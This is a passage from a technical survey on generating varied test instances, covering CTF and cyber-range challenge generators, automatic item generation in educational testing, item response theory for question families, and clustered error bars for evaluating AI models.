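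In Alpaca, a generator that Eckroth and colleagues published in 2019, the user specifies what the attacker has at the beginning and what the attacker should be able to reach, such as full control of a machine. Alpaca looks for combinations of vulnerabilities that lead from one to the other and writes the configuration files for machines that contain them. The user can also fix details such as the length of a password. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as an early proposal for generating the layout of a cyber range, a simulated network in which people or AI agents practice attacks.

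Designers of generators for testing AI models have to decide how much to vary the challenges, whether these are cryptography problems (Random-Crypto), small vulnerable programs (CyberSecEval 2) or services based on known flaws (VAST).

### Checking that an instance can be solved

A program that assembles challenges at random can easily produce one that can't be solved. For templated challenges, a script can often check for this by running a known solution on every instance. In MetaCTF, the author can run each program with the right input and see whether it prints "Good Job". Checking is harder when the generator changes the route to the flag.

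Each SecGen module can list the modules it needs and those it conflicts with. This prevents some failures, such as installing two versions of the same software that would interfere with each other. The developers also typically tested each other's code before adding it to the main version. These precautions apply to individual modules, however, which may still fail when combined. Schreuders and colleagues do not describe any program that tries to solve the finished machine.

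Fifty-nine students from ten British universities competed in a one-day contest on three machines generated by SecGen. The best team found 18 of the 21 flags, so at least 18 could be found. It isn't clear from the score whether that team missed the other three because they were difficult, because time ran out or because something was broken. Of the 21 students who answered a survey, 14 rated the difficulty as neither too easy nor too hard. This is encouraging, but the ratings cover only one set of machines and don't show how much the difficulty would vary if SecGen generated another.

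Alpaca's approach gives more assurance that a challenge can be solved, because the program starts with a route to the goal and then builds machines around it. The route works only if the software on those machines behaves as Alpaca's rules assume.

*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) adds new bugs to real programs to measure how many bugs automatic bug-finding tools miss. This measurement requires programs with known bugs. Existing collections were small, and they quickly stopped being useful as tests because developers could train their tools on the public bugs. A companion paper, *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016), proposes giving developers new programs on demand, with bugs unknown to them, and grading their results automatically.

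LAVA first runs a program on a sample file and tracks what happens to each byte of the file. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. Next, it finds a later point in the run where those bytes could make the program read or write outside the memory it should use. It then edits the source code so that this happens only if the bytes have a particular value. Because LAVA chooses the value, it can produce a file that triggers the bug. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so ordinary files are very unlikely to trigger it.

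Finally, LAVA compiles the altered program and runs it on the triggering file to check that it crashes as expected. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested 2,000 randomly chosen candidate bugs in each of four programs. The share that worked ranged from 9.6% in bash, a command-line program, to 53.2% in readelf, a tool for inspecting compiled programs. Most candidates failed in every program except readelf. The check took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes per candidate, which is practical for a few thousand bugs but not for all 1.2 million candidates in the largest program.

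A crash proves that a bug exists, but a CTF player has to use the bug to get the flag. The original LAVA bugs reliably crashed programs but weren't designed to be exploited in this way. In *AutoCTF*, Hulin, Davis and colleagues added types of bugs that players could exploit and held a week-long contest for university teams in May 2017. They wrote two small programs, of 239 and 364 lines, and made four versions of each. LAVA inserted the bugs in half of the eight versions, and people inserted them in the rest.

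Before releasing the challenges, the organizers wrote working exploits by hand for all but one to check that they were solvable. The winning team later solved the remaining one. Preparing a generated challenge took about an hour, but verifying that it was exploitable took several. Handmade challenges need the same verification, so the generator still saved work. Hulin and colleagues estimate that professionally made challenges for an American government contest cost about $15,000 each. But as long as experts have to write an exploit for every instance, a generator can't supply hundreds of verified instances cheaply.

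Reusing the two programs also saved the players effort. Three of the winning team's four solutions were for the same base program, which its members had taken the time to understand. Challenges that share a base program are therefore not independent tests, even if their bugs are in different places. The organizers also warn that an accidental bug in a base program would appear in every challenge made from it, and players could use it to solve them all.

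The generator also left recognizable traces. Players noticed that LAVA's bugs depended on a comparison with a fixed value, which looked unnatural. The organizers had added decoy bugs that caused crashes but couldn't be exploited, to stop players from comparing versions of a program to find what had changed. Some players easily recognized the decoys, but at least one got stuck trying to tell them from the real bugs. Hulin and colleagues regard the generated and handmade challenges as roughly equivalent because teams solved both kinds, but this evidence is thin because only three teams solved anything.

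The organizers also could not tell from the checks how hard the challenges would be. At New York University, 15 to 20 students took part on the first day, and all but two then dropped out. Nearly all were beginners, and the organizers concluded that they had misjudged the difficulty. It depended partly on things LAVA did not control, such as the size of the compiled program and which protections were switched on. Hulin and colleagues hoped to run more and larger contests, use the results to learn which features make a challenge hard, and eventually have a program assign the points.

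## Automatic item generation in educational testing

Educational test makers have studied how to control the difficulty of generated questions since the 1960s. As Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003) recount in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, Hively and colleagues wrote rules in 1968 that described every question an arithmetic test could contain. These early researchers knew they had to control difficulty, but psychologists couldn't yet explain why one question was harder than another.

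Computerized exams later made generated questions more attractive. When an exam runs on many dates, early test takers can pass questions on to later ones, so the organizers need a large stock. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite an estimate that a 40-question adaptive exam, in which the computer chooses each question based on the test taker's answers so far, needs at least 2,000 questions if it is held twice a year. Questions written by experts cost $1,500 to $2,500 each, so the stock would cost $3 million to $5 million.

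### Item models

Test makers call a question an item and a template an item model. Gierl and Lai's example comes from a medical licensing exam. The original question describes a 24-year-old man with a lump in his groin that appeared while he was lifting a piano, and asks what the doctor should do next. The template has slots for the patient's age and sex, the pain, the position of the lump, when it appeared, the physical findings and the blood test. Its rules exclude combinations that make no medical sense. For example, one type of painless hernia develops over months or years, so it doesn't fit a patient whose lump appeared a few hours ago. The program produced 256 questions from this template.

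Gierl and Lai then added a second layer of slots, which changed the final question and the wording and order of the sentences before it. This raised the total to 16,384 questions, although many of the new ones describe the same patients in different words. The second layer makes the questions look less alike, which matters because many test writers dismiss generated questions as "clones" or "Franken-items". It also makes their difficulty harder to predict, so test makers may have to try them on real test takers first.

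### An arithmetic template

Bejar and colleagues made templates from questions written for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for admission to graduate school. In one of these questions, 1 centimeter on a map represents 30 kilometers. The test taker has to decide whether the distance on the map between two cities 2,000 kilometers apart is greater or less than 60 centimeters. Dividing 2,000 by 30 gives 66.7 centimeters, so the map distance is greater.

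The template allows three scales (30, 60 or 90), two distances (2,000 or 4,000) and two sets of units (centimeters and kilometers, or inches and miles), which makes 12 instances. The program divides the distance by the scale and rounds the result down to a multiple of ten to get the figure for comparison. The six metric instances are as follows:

| Kilometers per centimeter | Distance in kilometers | Map distance in centimeters | Figure for comparison | Gap as a share of map distance |
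|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,000 | 66.7 | 60 | 10% |
| 60 | 2,000 | 33.3 | 30 | 10% |
| 90 | 2,000 | 22.2 | 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 4,000 | 133.3 | 130 | 2.5% |
| 60 | 4,000 | 66.7 | 60 | 10% |
| 90 | 4,000 | 44.4 | 40 | 10% |

Five of the six have the same relative gap between the two quantities. In the sixth, the quantities are much closer together, so a test taker who estimates instead of calculating is more likely to get it wrong. Whether this makes a noticeable difference depends on how people solve the problem, which the template's author can only guess.

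The template's correct answer also never changes, because the program always rounds down and so the map distance is always greater. Anyone who has heard the answer to one instance can answer all 12 without doing any arithmetic. Bejar and colleagues warn about this kind of problem and recommend templates whose instances differ enough that test takers can't rely on similarities between them.

### Radicals and incidentals

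The psychologist S. H. Irvine introduced the term "radicals" for features of a question that affect its difficulty, and "incidentals" for surface features that don't. Gierl, Zhou and Alves explain in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* that a designer changes only the incidentals to make isomorphs, but has to change at least one radical to make questions of different difficulty. In the map question, switching from centimeters to inches should be incidental. Giving the distance between the cities in meters would probably be radical, because the test taker would have to convert it.

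Calling a feature incidental is a prediction, and it can be wrong, as it was for the key in ZOR.

Test makers base such predictions on either weak or strong theory. With weak theory, the designer starts with a question whose difficulty is known from earlier test takers' results, changes only what experience suggests won't affect difficulty, and assumes that every instance is as hard as the original. With strong theory, the designer uses a psychological account of how people solve the problem to predict the difficulty of each instance. *Generative Response Modeling* (Bejar, 1996) described this goal as anticipating how a question will behave from knowledge of the mental processes it requires.

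Strong theory has worked best for simple tasks. *Real-Time Generative Adaptive Digit Span Testing* describes a large study of Navy recruits who took a computerized test of memory for strings of digits. The length of a string correlated with its difficulty at 0.98 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match), so a program could generate a new string and predict how hard it would be. Embretson applied strong theory to pattern-completion puzzles, and Bejar applied it to tasks that require mentally rotating an object. Few comparable theories exist for broad subjects such as medicine. Gierl and Lai based their hernia template on two physicians' accounts of how they reason through such cases. Such accounts help a designer write sensible questions, but not predict how many test takers will answer each one correctly.

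Most generated hacking challenges are closer to weak theory, because their designers vary the details of an attack they already know. But the designers often have no original challenge of known difficulty to start from. A template made from an NYU CTF Bench challenge, for example, would rely on the contest writers' guess at how hard that challenge is.

### Are the instances equally hard?

Bejar and colleagues tested weak theory on the GRE's mathematics section. They turned 147 questions from a published pool of 408 into templates. Experienced staff wrote out sample instances of each template and rejected templates whose instances seemed too uneven in difficulty. The researchers then gave a 28-question adaptive test to paid volunteers who had already taken the real GRE, and 243 of them completed it with usable data. For each person, a program generated between 14 and 21 of the questions from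 templates during the test.

The new scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the volunteers' earlier GRE scores, about as high as the correlation between two attempts at the real test, so the generated questions ranked people about as well as ordinary ones do. But the average score fell from 718 to 693. Bejar and colleagues suggest that the volunteers were less motivated than at the real exam, and that people with unusually high scores tend to do a little worse the next time. Both explanations are plausible, but no comparison group took a version without generated questions, so the study can't rule out that the generated questions were harder.

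Differences in difficulty between instances can also average out in a total score, because a test taker who gets a hard instance of one template may get an easy instance of another. In the researchers' simulations, scores became less precise when instances varied in difficulty, but they were not too high or too low on average. A longer test can make up for the lost precision.

In the second part of the study, Bejar and colleagues compared instances of the same template by randomly assigning 277 people to one of three versions of a fixed test. The first 20 questions in each version came from the same 20 templates in the same order. The correlations in question difficulty between versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, and people took similar amounts of time on instances of the same template.

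Bejar and colleagues conclude that the instances were highly equivalent, but these correlations mainly show that the same templates were hard in each version. The correlations could be high even if one instance of a template were somewhat harder than another. Only about 92 people took each version, so a gap of up to about 14 percentage points on a single question could be due to chance. The volunteers were also unusually good at mathematics, with an average earlier score of 718 compared with 565 for all GRE takers.

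Testing organizations still rarely use generated questions in real exams, according to *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, a study of mathematics questions for schoolchildren in Luxembourg. It lists Sandip Sinharay and Matthew Johnson's work on a large admissions test as one of the few exceptions. In *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models* (2005), they developed several checks of how equivalent the questions generated from a template are, ranging from rough measures to a formal statistical one. They also warned that researchers still needed to work out how to score tests made from templates. Their case study, *Use of Item Models in a Large-Scale Admissions Test* (2008), applies a statistical model of whole families of questions.

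*Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty* (Chen, Zilles and colleagues, 2019) analyzed students' results on more than 300 templates from four university science and engineering courses over two years. For most templates, the values in the slots had no significant effect on difficulty. This is encouraging, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that a template's instances are equally hard, especially if few students attempted each one.

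Slots with fewer than ten possible values were more likely to affect difficulty than slots with a large range. A slot with few values sometimes changes the structure of the problem, for example by making a force point up instead of down, while a slot with many values more often changes only the numbers in the calculation. But a large range can still contain an exceptional value, as ZOR's 256 possible keys did. The researchers could usually see why a template's instances differed in difficulty once they had the results. This suggests testers should collect results before trusting a template, then repair the few templates that cause trouble.

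Instructors in these courses could also estimate a template's overall difficulty before an exam. Chen, West and Zilles (2019), in *Predicting the difficulty of automatic item generators on exams*, made such estimates from students' results in earlier practice. The predicted share of correct answers was within 5% of the actual share on average.

Generated questions were most likely to be equivalent when their template covered a narrow skill, was based on a proven question, and varied only numbers or other minor details. Expert review before the test probably helped too. All of this evidence comes from tests of people, and a change that people hardly notice may still affect an AI model.

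### When surface changes matter

Psychologists have found that puzzles with the same structure can differ greatly in difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Other versions use monsters holding globes, and the monsters either pass the globes to each other or change the globes' sizes. Every legal move in one version corresponds to a legal move in the others, but people solved the three-disk original in less than two minutes on average and needed about half an hour for the version in which globes change size. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon reported in 1985 that the hardest version they studied took up to 16 times as long as the easiest.

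One explanation is that some versions require people to keep more in mind while they plan. A puzzle's difficulty also depends partly on the tools available, as well as on its structure and wording. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could move the objects on a screen solved the version with changing globes in half the time that others needed with pencil and paper.

The monster puzzles change the whole story and the form of the rules, much more than most templates do. Studies of programming exams have tested smaller changes. In *Superficial Code-guise*, Fowler and Zilles (2021) rewrote Python questions for a large introductory course using eight types of change, such as renaming a function, swapping the order of its inputs or replacing text with a list. In one question, they changed the required function from summing the last three numbers in a list to summing the first five. They analyzed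 22,454 submissions.

Overall, each type of change raised or lowered the estimated chance of a correct answer by at most 9 percentage points. Fowler and Zilles call the changes mostly neutral. That may be good enough for a short classroom quiz, but a 9-point shift would be a problem when comparing two AI models with close scores.

The effects were larger when students had already seen the original question in their homework. For these questions, changing the type of data lowered the chance of a correct answer by 15 points, and swapping the order of the inputs lowered it by 23, although the second figure comes from only three questions and has a wide margin of error. When the originals had appeared only on exams, no type of change had an effect of more than 11 points. A rewritten question can be harder for everyone, or harder only for people who remember the original. The results for originals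 that students hadn't practiced give some idea of how much the rewriting itself contributes.

The study can't show why students did worse on rewritten homework questions. Some may have memorized the original solutions without understanding them. Others may have copied from saved answers, since the exams took place online during the pandemic, without in-person supervision. Many questions also had two or three changes, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

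A follow-up over several semesters, *Quickly Producing "Isomorphic" Exercises* (2024), found that students scored 5 to 11 points higher on versions available in their study materials than on new ones. More substantial changes again tended to make questions harder, but the effect of a given change varied between semesters. A designer who measures the effect of renaming a function in one question therefore can't assume it will be the same in others.

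Even versions of a question that look almost identical may require different amounts of work. In *Data-Driven Investigation into Variants of Code Writing Questions*, Butler, Challen and Xie studied three programming exams, each taken by 722 to 827 students. Instructors had written four versions of each question by hand. In one set, students had to count the even, odd, positive or negative numbers in a list, and the model solutions differed in only one essential line. Across the exams, some versions produced different scores, while others produced equal scores but differed significantly in how much effort they took. In a test with a strict time limit or budget, a version that takes more work could cause more failures.

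### How many versions stop shared answers from helping

Students who get different numbers can still share the method, as picoCTF teams can. Chen, West and Zilles (2018), in *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?*, measured how much this sharing helped in an engineering course with 425 students. Each exam was open for several days, so early takers could describe it to later ones. Some exam questions came from templates that students could also practice in the homework system. For some questions, everyone got the same template with different numbers, while for others the computer chose at random from a pool of two or four templates.

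The researchers had no direct evidence of cheating, so they looked for students who practiced an exam's templates far more often than chance would explain in the time between the exam opening and their own attempt. On average, they flagged 5.5% of students per exam. They then compared the flagged students' scores with everyone else's, adjusting for differences in ability by using exam questions that nobody could practice.

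With one template, the flagged students had an advantage of about 13 percentage points, even though their questions used different numbers from those given to students who took the exam earlier. The advantage fell to about 3 points with two templates and about 2 points with four, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding a few templates therefore reduced the advantage much more than changing the numbers alone.

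These estimates are rough because only eight exam questions used pools of two and only eight used pools of four. The instructors also hadn't tried to make the pools equally difficult. Students who weren't flagged already averaged 89% on the questions from pools of two, which left little room to do better, so the 3-point advantage is probably too low. Silva, West and Zilles (2020) also found that randomized questions reduced the already small advantage of taking an exam at a flexible time, which was about 3% on average.

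Larger pools helped partly because the flagged students knew less about what could appear. When there was only one template, the share of exam templates they had practiced was 43 percentage points higher than for other students, compared with 17 points higher with pools of four. Chen and colleagues suggest that students also found it harder to memorize solutions to more problems. They speculate that with enough templates, instructors could publish all of them, because learning the subject would be easier than memorizing every solution. A pool of four won't necessarily protect a test of AI models, which can learn from far more published solutions than a student can study in a few days.

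## Statistical models for families of generated questions

A raw score depends on both the test taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory, a branch of statistics, separates the two by estimating them on a common scale. Glas's *Item response theory in educational assessment and evaluation* lists linking scores from different tests and running adaptive exams among the theory's uses. Later versions of the theory cover whole families of questions, so a test maker can use a question that nobody has tried before.

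### Ability and difficulty

The simplest model takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test taker an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. Baghaei and Kubinger (2015), in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R*, give its formula, in which e is a constant of about 2.718:

chance of a correct answer = e^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + e^(*θ* − *b*))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. A student with an ability of 1 therefore has a 73% chance on a fractions question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on a word problem of difficulty 2.

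A statistician estimates a student's ability by finding the value of *θ* that makes the student's answers most likely. Suppose a student gets 14 out of 20 on questions that all have difficulty 0. The best estimate is 0.85, the ability that gives a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. If another student gets 14 out of 20 on questions of difficulty 1, the estimate is 1.85 because the questions were harder.

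The difficulties come from an earlier trial in which many people answered the questions. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the model's predictions. Statisticians often set it at the average ability of the people in the trial, so two sets of questions tried on different groups aren't automatically on the same scale. Putting them on the same scale requires some questions or test takers in common, or good reason to think the groups were equally able.

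The Rasch model assumes that every question separates strong students from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by multiplying *θ* − *b* by a number *a*, called the discrimination, which can differ from question to question. Stata's *Bayesian binary item response theory models using bayesmh* (2016) describes a simpler version in which all questions share one value of *a*. If *a* is 2, a student one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a student one unit below has a 12% chance. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of the student's ability. Confusing wording could lower *a*. Some models add a third number for the chance of guessing correctly, which is useful for multiple-choice questions.

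### Predicting difficulty from features

In 1973, Fischer published the linear logistic test model, which breaks a question's difficulty down into the contributions of its features:

*b* = *q*₁*η*₁ + *q*₂*η*₂ + …

Each *η* is the difficulty that one feature adds each time it occurs, and each *q* is the number of times the feature occurs in the question. Suppose that a two-digit subtraction without borrowing has a difficulty of −1, each borrowing step adds 0.8, and a third digit adds 0.3. Then 58 − 23 has a difficulty of −1, and 52 − 17, which needs one borrowing step, has a difficulty of −0.2. The model predicts a difficulty of 0.9 for 523 − 178, which has a third digit and needs two borrowing steps. A student with an ability of 0 would have a 73% chance of answering the first question correctly, 55% for the second and 29% for the third.

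The model must have fewer features than questions, or it could match any set of difficulties without explaining them. To check the choice of features, researchers estimate each question's difficulty separately with the Rasch model and then see how closely the sums reproduce those estimates.

Fischer's first application in education was a calculus test of 29 questions. He listed eight operations that the questions required, such as differentiating a polynomial or using the quotient rule. The sums of the operations' difficulties had a correlation of 0.87 with the separately estimated difficulties of the questions, although two of the eight operations did not contribute significantly. This is a good result for such a short list, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation in difficulty unexplained. Baghaei and Kubinger also describe a study by Chen, MacDonald and Leu in which 2,612 Taiwanese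 students answered questions on fractions, and the correlation was 0.95.

Other studies found that difficulty came partly from features unrelated to the subject. Kubinger listed the steps needed to solve questions in a university statistics exam, such as checking whether the data were paired, but these steps didn't adequately explain the difficulties. A model based on them fit as well as the Rasch model only when it also included features such as a question's position in the booklet and the length of its text. Embretson and Wetzel found that the difficulty of multiple-choice reading questions depended more on choosing between the answers than on the passage. A template's designer could easily leave out such features, because they aren't part of the skill being tested.

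Fischer's model also implies that two questions with the same features are equally hard. In the invented example, 52 − 17 and 81 − 34 would both have a difficulty of −0.2, even if students often make a particular mistake with one of them. Later versions add an error term to the sum, which is zero on average but differs between questions, so one subtraction might have a difficulty of −0.3 and the other −0.1.

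### A mean and a spread for each family

*Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* (Glas and van der Linden, 2003) proposed a two-level model of question families. The lower level is an ordinary item response model for each question. The upper level describes how questions vary within a family. In the simplest form, each question's difficulty is drawn at random from a normal distribution with its family's mean *μ* and variance *σ*². In the full model, questions in a family can also differ in discrimination and in how easy they are to guess.

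The standard deviation, *σ*, is the square root of the variance, and about two-thirds of a family's instances have difficulties within one standard deviation of the mean. Suppose two families of long-division questions both have a mean difficulty of 0.5, but *σ* is 0.2 in one and 1 in the other. A student with an ability of 0.5 has a 45% to 55% chance of answering correctly on about two-thirds of the instances in the first family, and a 27% to 73% chance on about two-thirds of those in the second. For most purposes, a test maker could treat the first family's instances as interchangeable, but not the second's.

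Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, combined this model with Fischer's. In their version, the features that should affect difficulty (the radicals) determine a family's mean difficulty, and the surface details (the incidentals) produce the spread around it. They applied it to a children's intelligence test of picture puzzles. Each puzzle shows one geometrical figure changing into another, and the child chooses the picture that results from changing a third figure in the same way. The test had 11 families of three puzzles each, and 1,350 children aged 6 to 14 took it.

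In a model with a separate mean for each family, differences between families explained about 90% of the variation in the puzzles' difficulty. The within-family variance was 0.124, or a standard deviation of 0.35. A child with a 50% chance of solving a family's average puzzle would have about a 64% chance on a puzzle one standard deviation easier and a 36% chance on one that much harder. That is a large difference for puzzles that should be equally hard. However, the variance estimate is rough because each family had only three puzzles and the researchers had to assume that all the families had the same variance.

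Geerlings and colleagues then tried to predict the means of ten of the families from only two features, the number of changes and the number of shapes in the first figure. Both features made puzzles harder, but the predictions were clearly off for four families. The share of variation that the model explained fell to 78%, and the estimated within-family variance rose from 0.124 to 0.284. The puzzles were the same, but the within-family estimate now included the model's errors in predicting the family means. A large estimated spread can therefore mean either that the designer has overlooked a feature or that the generator produces instances of uneven difficulty.

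The children also gave more wrong answers than expected to the first puzzle in each of the first five families. These were the first puzzles that most of them saw, and Geerlings and colleagues suggest that the children were still warming up. An effect of question order can look like a difference between instances unless the order varies.

### What happens when scorers ignore the spread

*Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions* (Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson, 2003) summarizes a family with a single curve, the family expected response function. For each level of ability, the curve gives the chance of answering a randomly generated instance correctly. It is the average of the curves of all the instances the family could produce.

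Suppose half the instances of a percentages template have a difficulty of −1 and half have a difficulty of 1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The table compares this family with a single question of difficulty 0.

| Student's ability | Chance on an easy instance | Chance on a hard instance | Chance on a random instance | Chance on a question of difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
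| 0 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 88% |

The chance of answering a random instance correctly rises more slowly with ability than the chance of answering the single question correctly. If scorers treat every instance as having difficulty 0, they will therefore underestimate strong students and overestimate weak ones. A student with an ability of 2 gets about 84% of random instances right, so the scorers will estimate an ability of 1.67. They will estimate −1.67 for a student whose ability is −2. These errors can cancel out in a class average, so a correct average doesn't prove that individual scores are correct.

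The scorers will also overstate how precisely the test measures ability. On a test with one question from each of 20 such families, they would calculate a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.45 for a student of average ability. With the correct curve, which stretches the estimates back to the right scale, the standard error is 0.57. To reduce it to 0.45, the test would need about 32 families.

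The problem is worse if everyone in a class gets the same instances, because the errors no longer average out across students. Suppose that two classes of 1,000 students each take the 20-family test, all the students have an ability of 0, and each class gets its own set of instances. Because one set may happen to contain more hard instances, the classes' average scores typically differ by about 7 percentage points. A scorer who considered only the 20,000 answers from each class would report a standard error of about half a point for this difference and wrongly conclude that one class was better. Testing more students wouldn't help. The scorer would have to use more families, give both classes the same instances, give each student different ones, or measure each instance's difficulty.

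Yan (2023), in *Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items*, compared several models on simulated tests. Models that included the differences between instances estimated ability more accurately, especially when the within-family variance was relatively large. A simpler model may do nearly as well if the variance is small.

### Using an instance that nobody has tried

Once test makers know a family's mean and variance, they can generate a new instance and use it immediately. They know the distribution of its difficulty, though not the exact value, so they can score the answer with the family expected response function. In *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration* (2003), Sinharay and colleagues suggested that calibrating only the families might be enough, which would save a lot of work. An adaptive exam could then generate each question from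 the family that best suits the student's current estimated ability.

*Optimal test design with rule-based item generation* also covers generating a test directly from calibrated features. In the subtraction example, a test maker who knew the effects of borrowing and extra digits could generate a question with three borrowing steps and predict its difficulty by adding those effects, even if nobody had tried that family. But if the third borrowing step is much harder than the first two, the predicted difficulty will be too low for every instance of the new family.

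Calibrating a family requires a trial with several of its instances. If the trial uses *M* instances and *N* students answer one each, the variance of the error in the estimated mean is roughly *σ*²/*M* + 4/*N*. The first term comes from the choice of instances and the second from chance in the students' answers. (The figure 4 applies when the students' abilities are known and close to the difficulty of the questions.)

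Suppose that *σ* is 1 and 500 students take part. If they all answer the same instance, the typical error in the family's mean difficulty is about 1, because the trial measures that instance very well but provides little information about the rest. If the students are divided among 10 instances, the error is 0.33, and with 50 instances it is 0.17. Increasing the number of students to 5,000 while keeping 10 instances would reduce the error only from 0.33 to 0.32.

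Geerlings and colleagues studied this choice in simulations with 8 or 16 families, 10 or 20 instances per family, and 500 or 1,000 test takers. Each test taker answered one instance from every family. With 8 families and 500 test takers, going from 10 to 20 instances per family reduced the average error in the families' mean difficulties from 0.114 to 0.103, even though only 25 people instead of 50 answered each instance. The estimates for individual instances got worse, but these matter less if the test will use new instances.

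The gain was small because the instances varied little in these simulations. With 16 families and 1,000 people, the average error was slightly higher with 20 instances (0.056, compared with 0.052), although the estimates of the means varied less between simulations. The number of families made a bigger difference. With 500 people and 10 instances per family, going from 8 to 16 families reduced the error from 0.114 to 0.065. This was partly because the longer test measured each person's ability more accurately, and partly because the families shared features, so answers to one family also helped to estimate the difficulty of others.

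Estimating the within-family variance in difficulty takes more instances than estimating the mean. Even if a trial measured the difficulty of 10 instances perfectly, the typical error in the variance would be almost half its true value. When each family has few instances, Geerlings and colleagues recommend assuming that all families have the same variance and estimating it from their pooled data. This makes the estimate more stable, but it can hide a single template whose instances vary far more in difficulty than those of the others. *A Framework for the Pre-Calibration of Automatically Generated Items* proposes another model, whose mean and variance parameters are meant to measure a generator's quality directly.

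A bell curve also describes some families badly. A trial of a few instances of picoCTF's ZOR would probably have missed the single unencrypted message, and the model would then have predicted that an instance that easy would almost never occur. Statistical calibration therefore doesn't replace checks on every instance. Geerlings and colleagues recommend that if a trial shows that a supposedly incidental detail matters, such as the size of the numbers in a question, it should be made a radical, with its own effect in the model.

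The models also assume that a feature adds the same difficulty for everyone. Geerlings and colleagues point out that this may be false if people can solve a question in different ways. A long multiplication may be much harder than a short one for students who work in their heads, but not for students who write down each step. A family calibrated on one group may therefore have a different mean or spread of difficulty for another.

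Changing more surface details to guard against memorization may also increase the within-family variance and make scores less precise. This loss of precision is sometimes acceptable, provided that the test maker measures the variance and includes it in the error bars.

### Why related questions carry less information

The examples so far have used one question per family. A generator makes it easy to ask many, but a student who gets one instance right will probably get others from the same template right. The family model doesn't fully account for this because it gives each student a single ability, so it can't represent a student who is weak at mathematics in general but knows the trick behind one template.

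In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) of Anthropic treats the questions in a language model test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. The usual standard error for the share of correct answers *s* on *n* questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which assumes that the questions were independent draws. If they came in related groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences.

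To calculate the clustered standard error, the tester first squares the usual standard error. For every pair of different questions in the same group, the tester then subtracts the test's average score from each of the two scores and multiplies the results. The product is positive if both scores are above average or both are below. The tester adds up these products, counting each pair in both orders, and divides the sum by the square of the total number of questions. The tester adds this to the squared standard error and takes the square root.

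Suppose a school test has five questions from each of ten templates, and a student gets every question right for six templates and every question wrong for the other four. The score is 60%. The usual formula treats the test as 50 independent questions and gives a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 15.5 points, the same as the usual formula gives for ten questions, because the extra four questions per template added no information. If the answers within each template had been unrelated, the two standard errors would have been about the same. Real tests usually fall between these two cases.

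Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column in the table, calculated from Miller's ratios, is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
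|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures the average score less precisely, so the number of questions alone is a poor guide to a test's precision. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating error bars, attributes the threefold difference in their size to repeated attempts at the same question, but Miller's figures come from different questions about the same passage.

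MGSM is the most like a generated test, because each group consists of versions of one problem. If a test has *m* questions per group and the scores within a group have a correlation of *r*, clustering multiplies the squared standard error by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For MGSM, the correlation calculated from Miller's figures is about 0.28. If it stayed the same, translating the problems into 100 languages instead of ten would raise the number of questions to 25,000, but the equivalent number of independent questions would rise only from about 700 to about 870. No number of translations would raise it above 900. Writing more problems, or more templates for a generated test, could raise it without limit.

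Repeated attempts at the same questions have a similar limit. They reduce the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, in which a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, a second attempt at every question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and unlimited attempts would reduce it by two-thirds.

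Testers can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same questions and analyzing the difference in score on each one. Suppose the models' overall scores each have a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the models took separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 points. If they took the same questions, their scores would usually be correlated, because a hard question tends to lower both. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 4 points. Testers can generate the same questions for both models by using the same seeds. When the questions come in families, testers should also cluster the standard error of the difference by family.

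Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. In one example, Miller calculates that 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The example uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference between two scores, but scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 give 1/12, so the corrected figure is about 730. Both figures are for independent questions, so a test with 30 templates whose instances are nearly identical would fall far short, even with thousands of instances.

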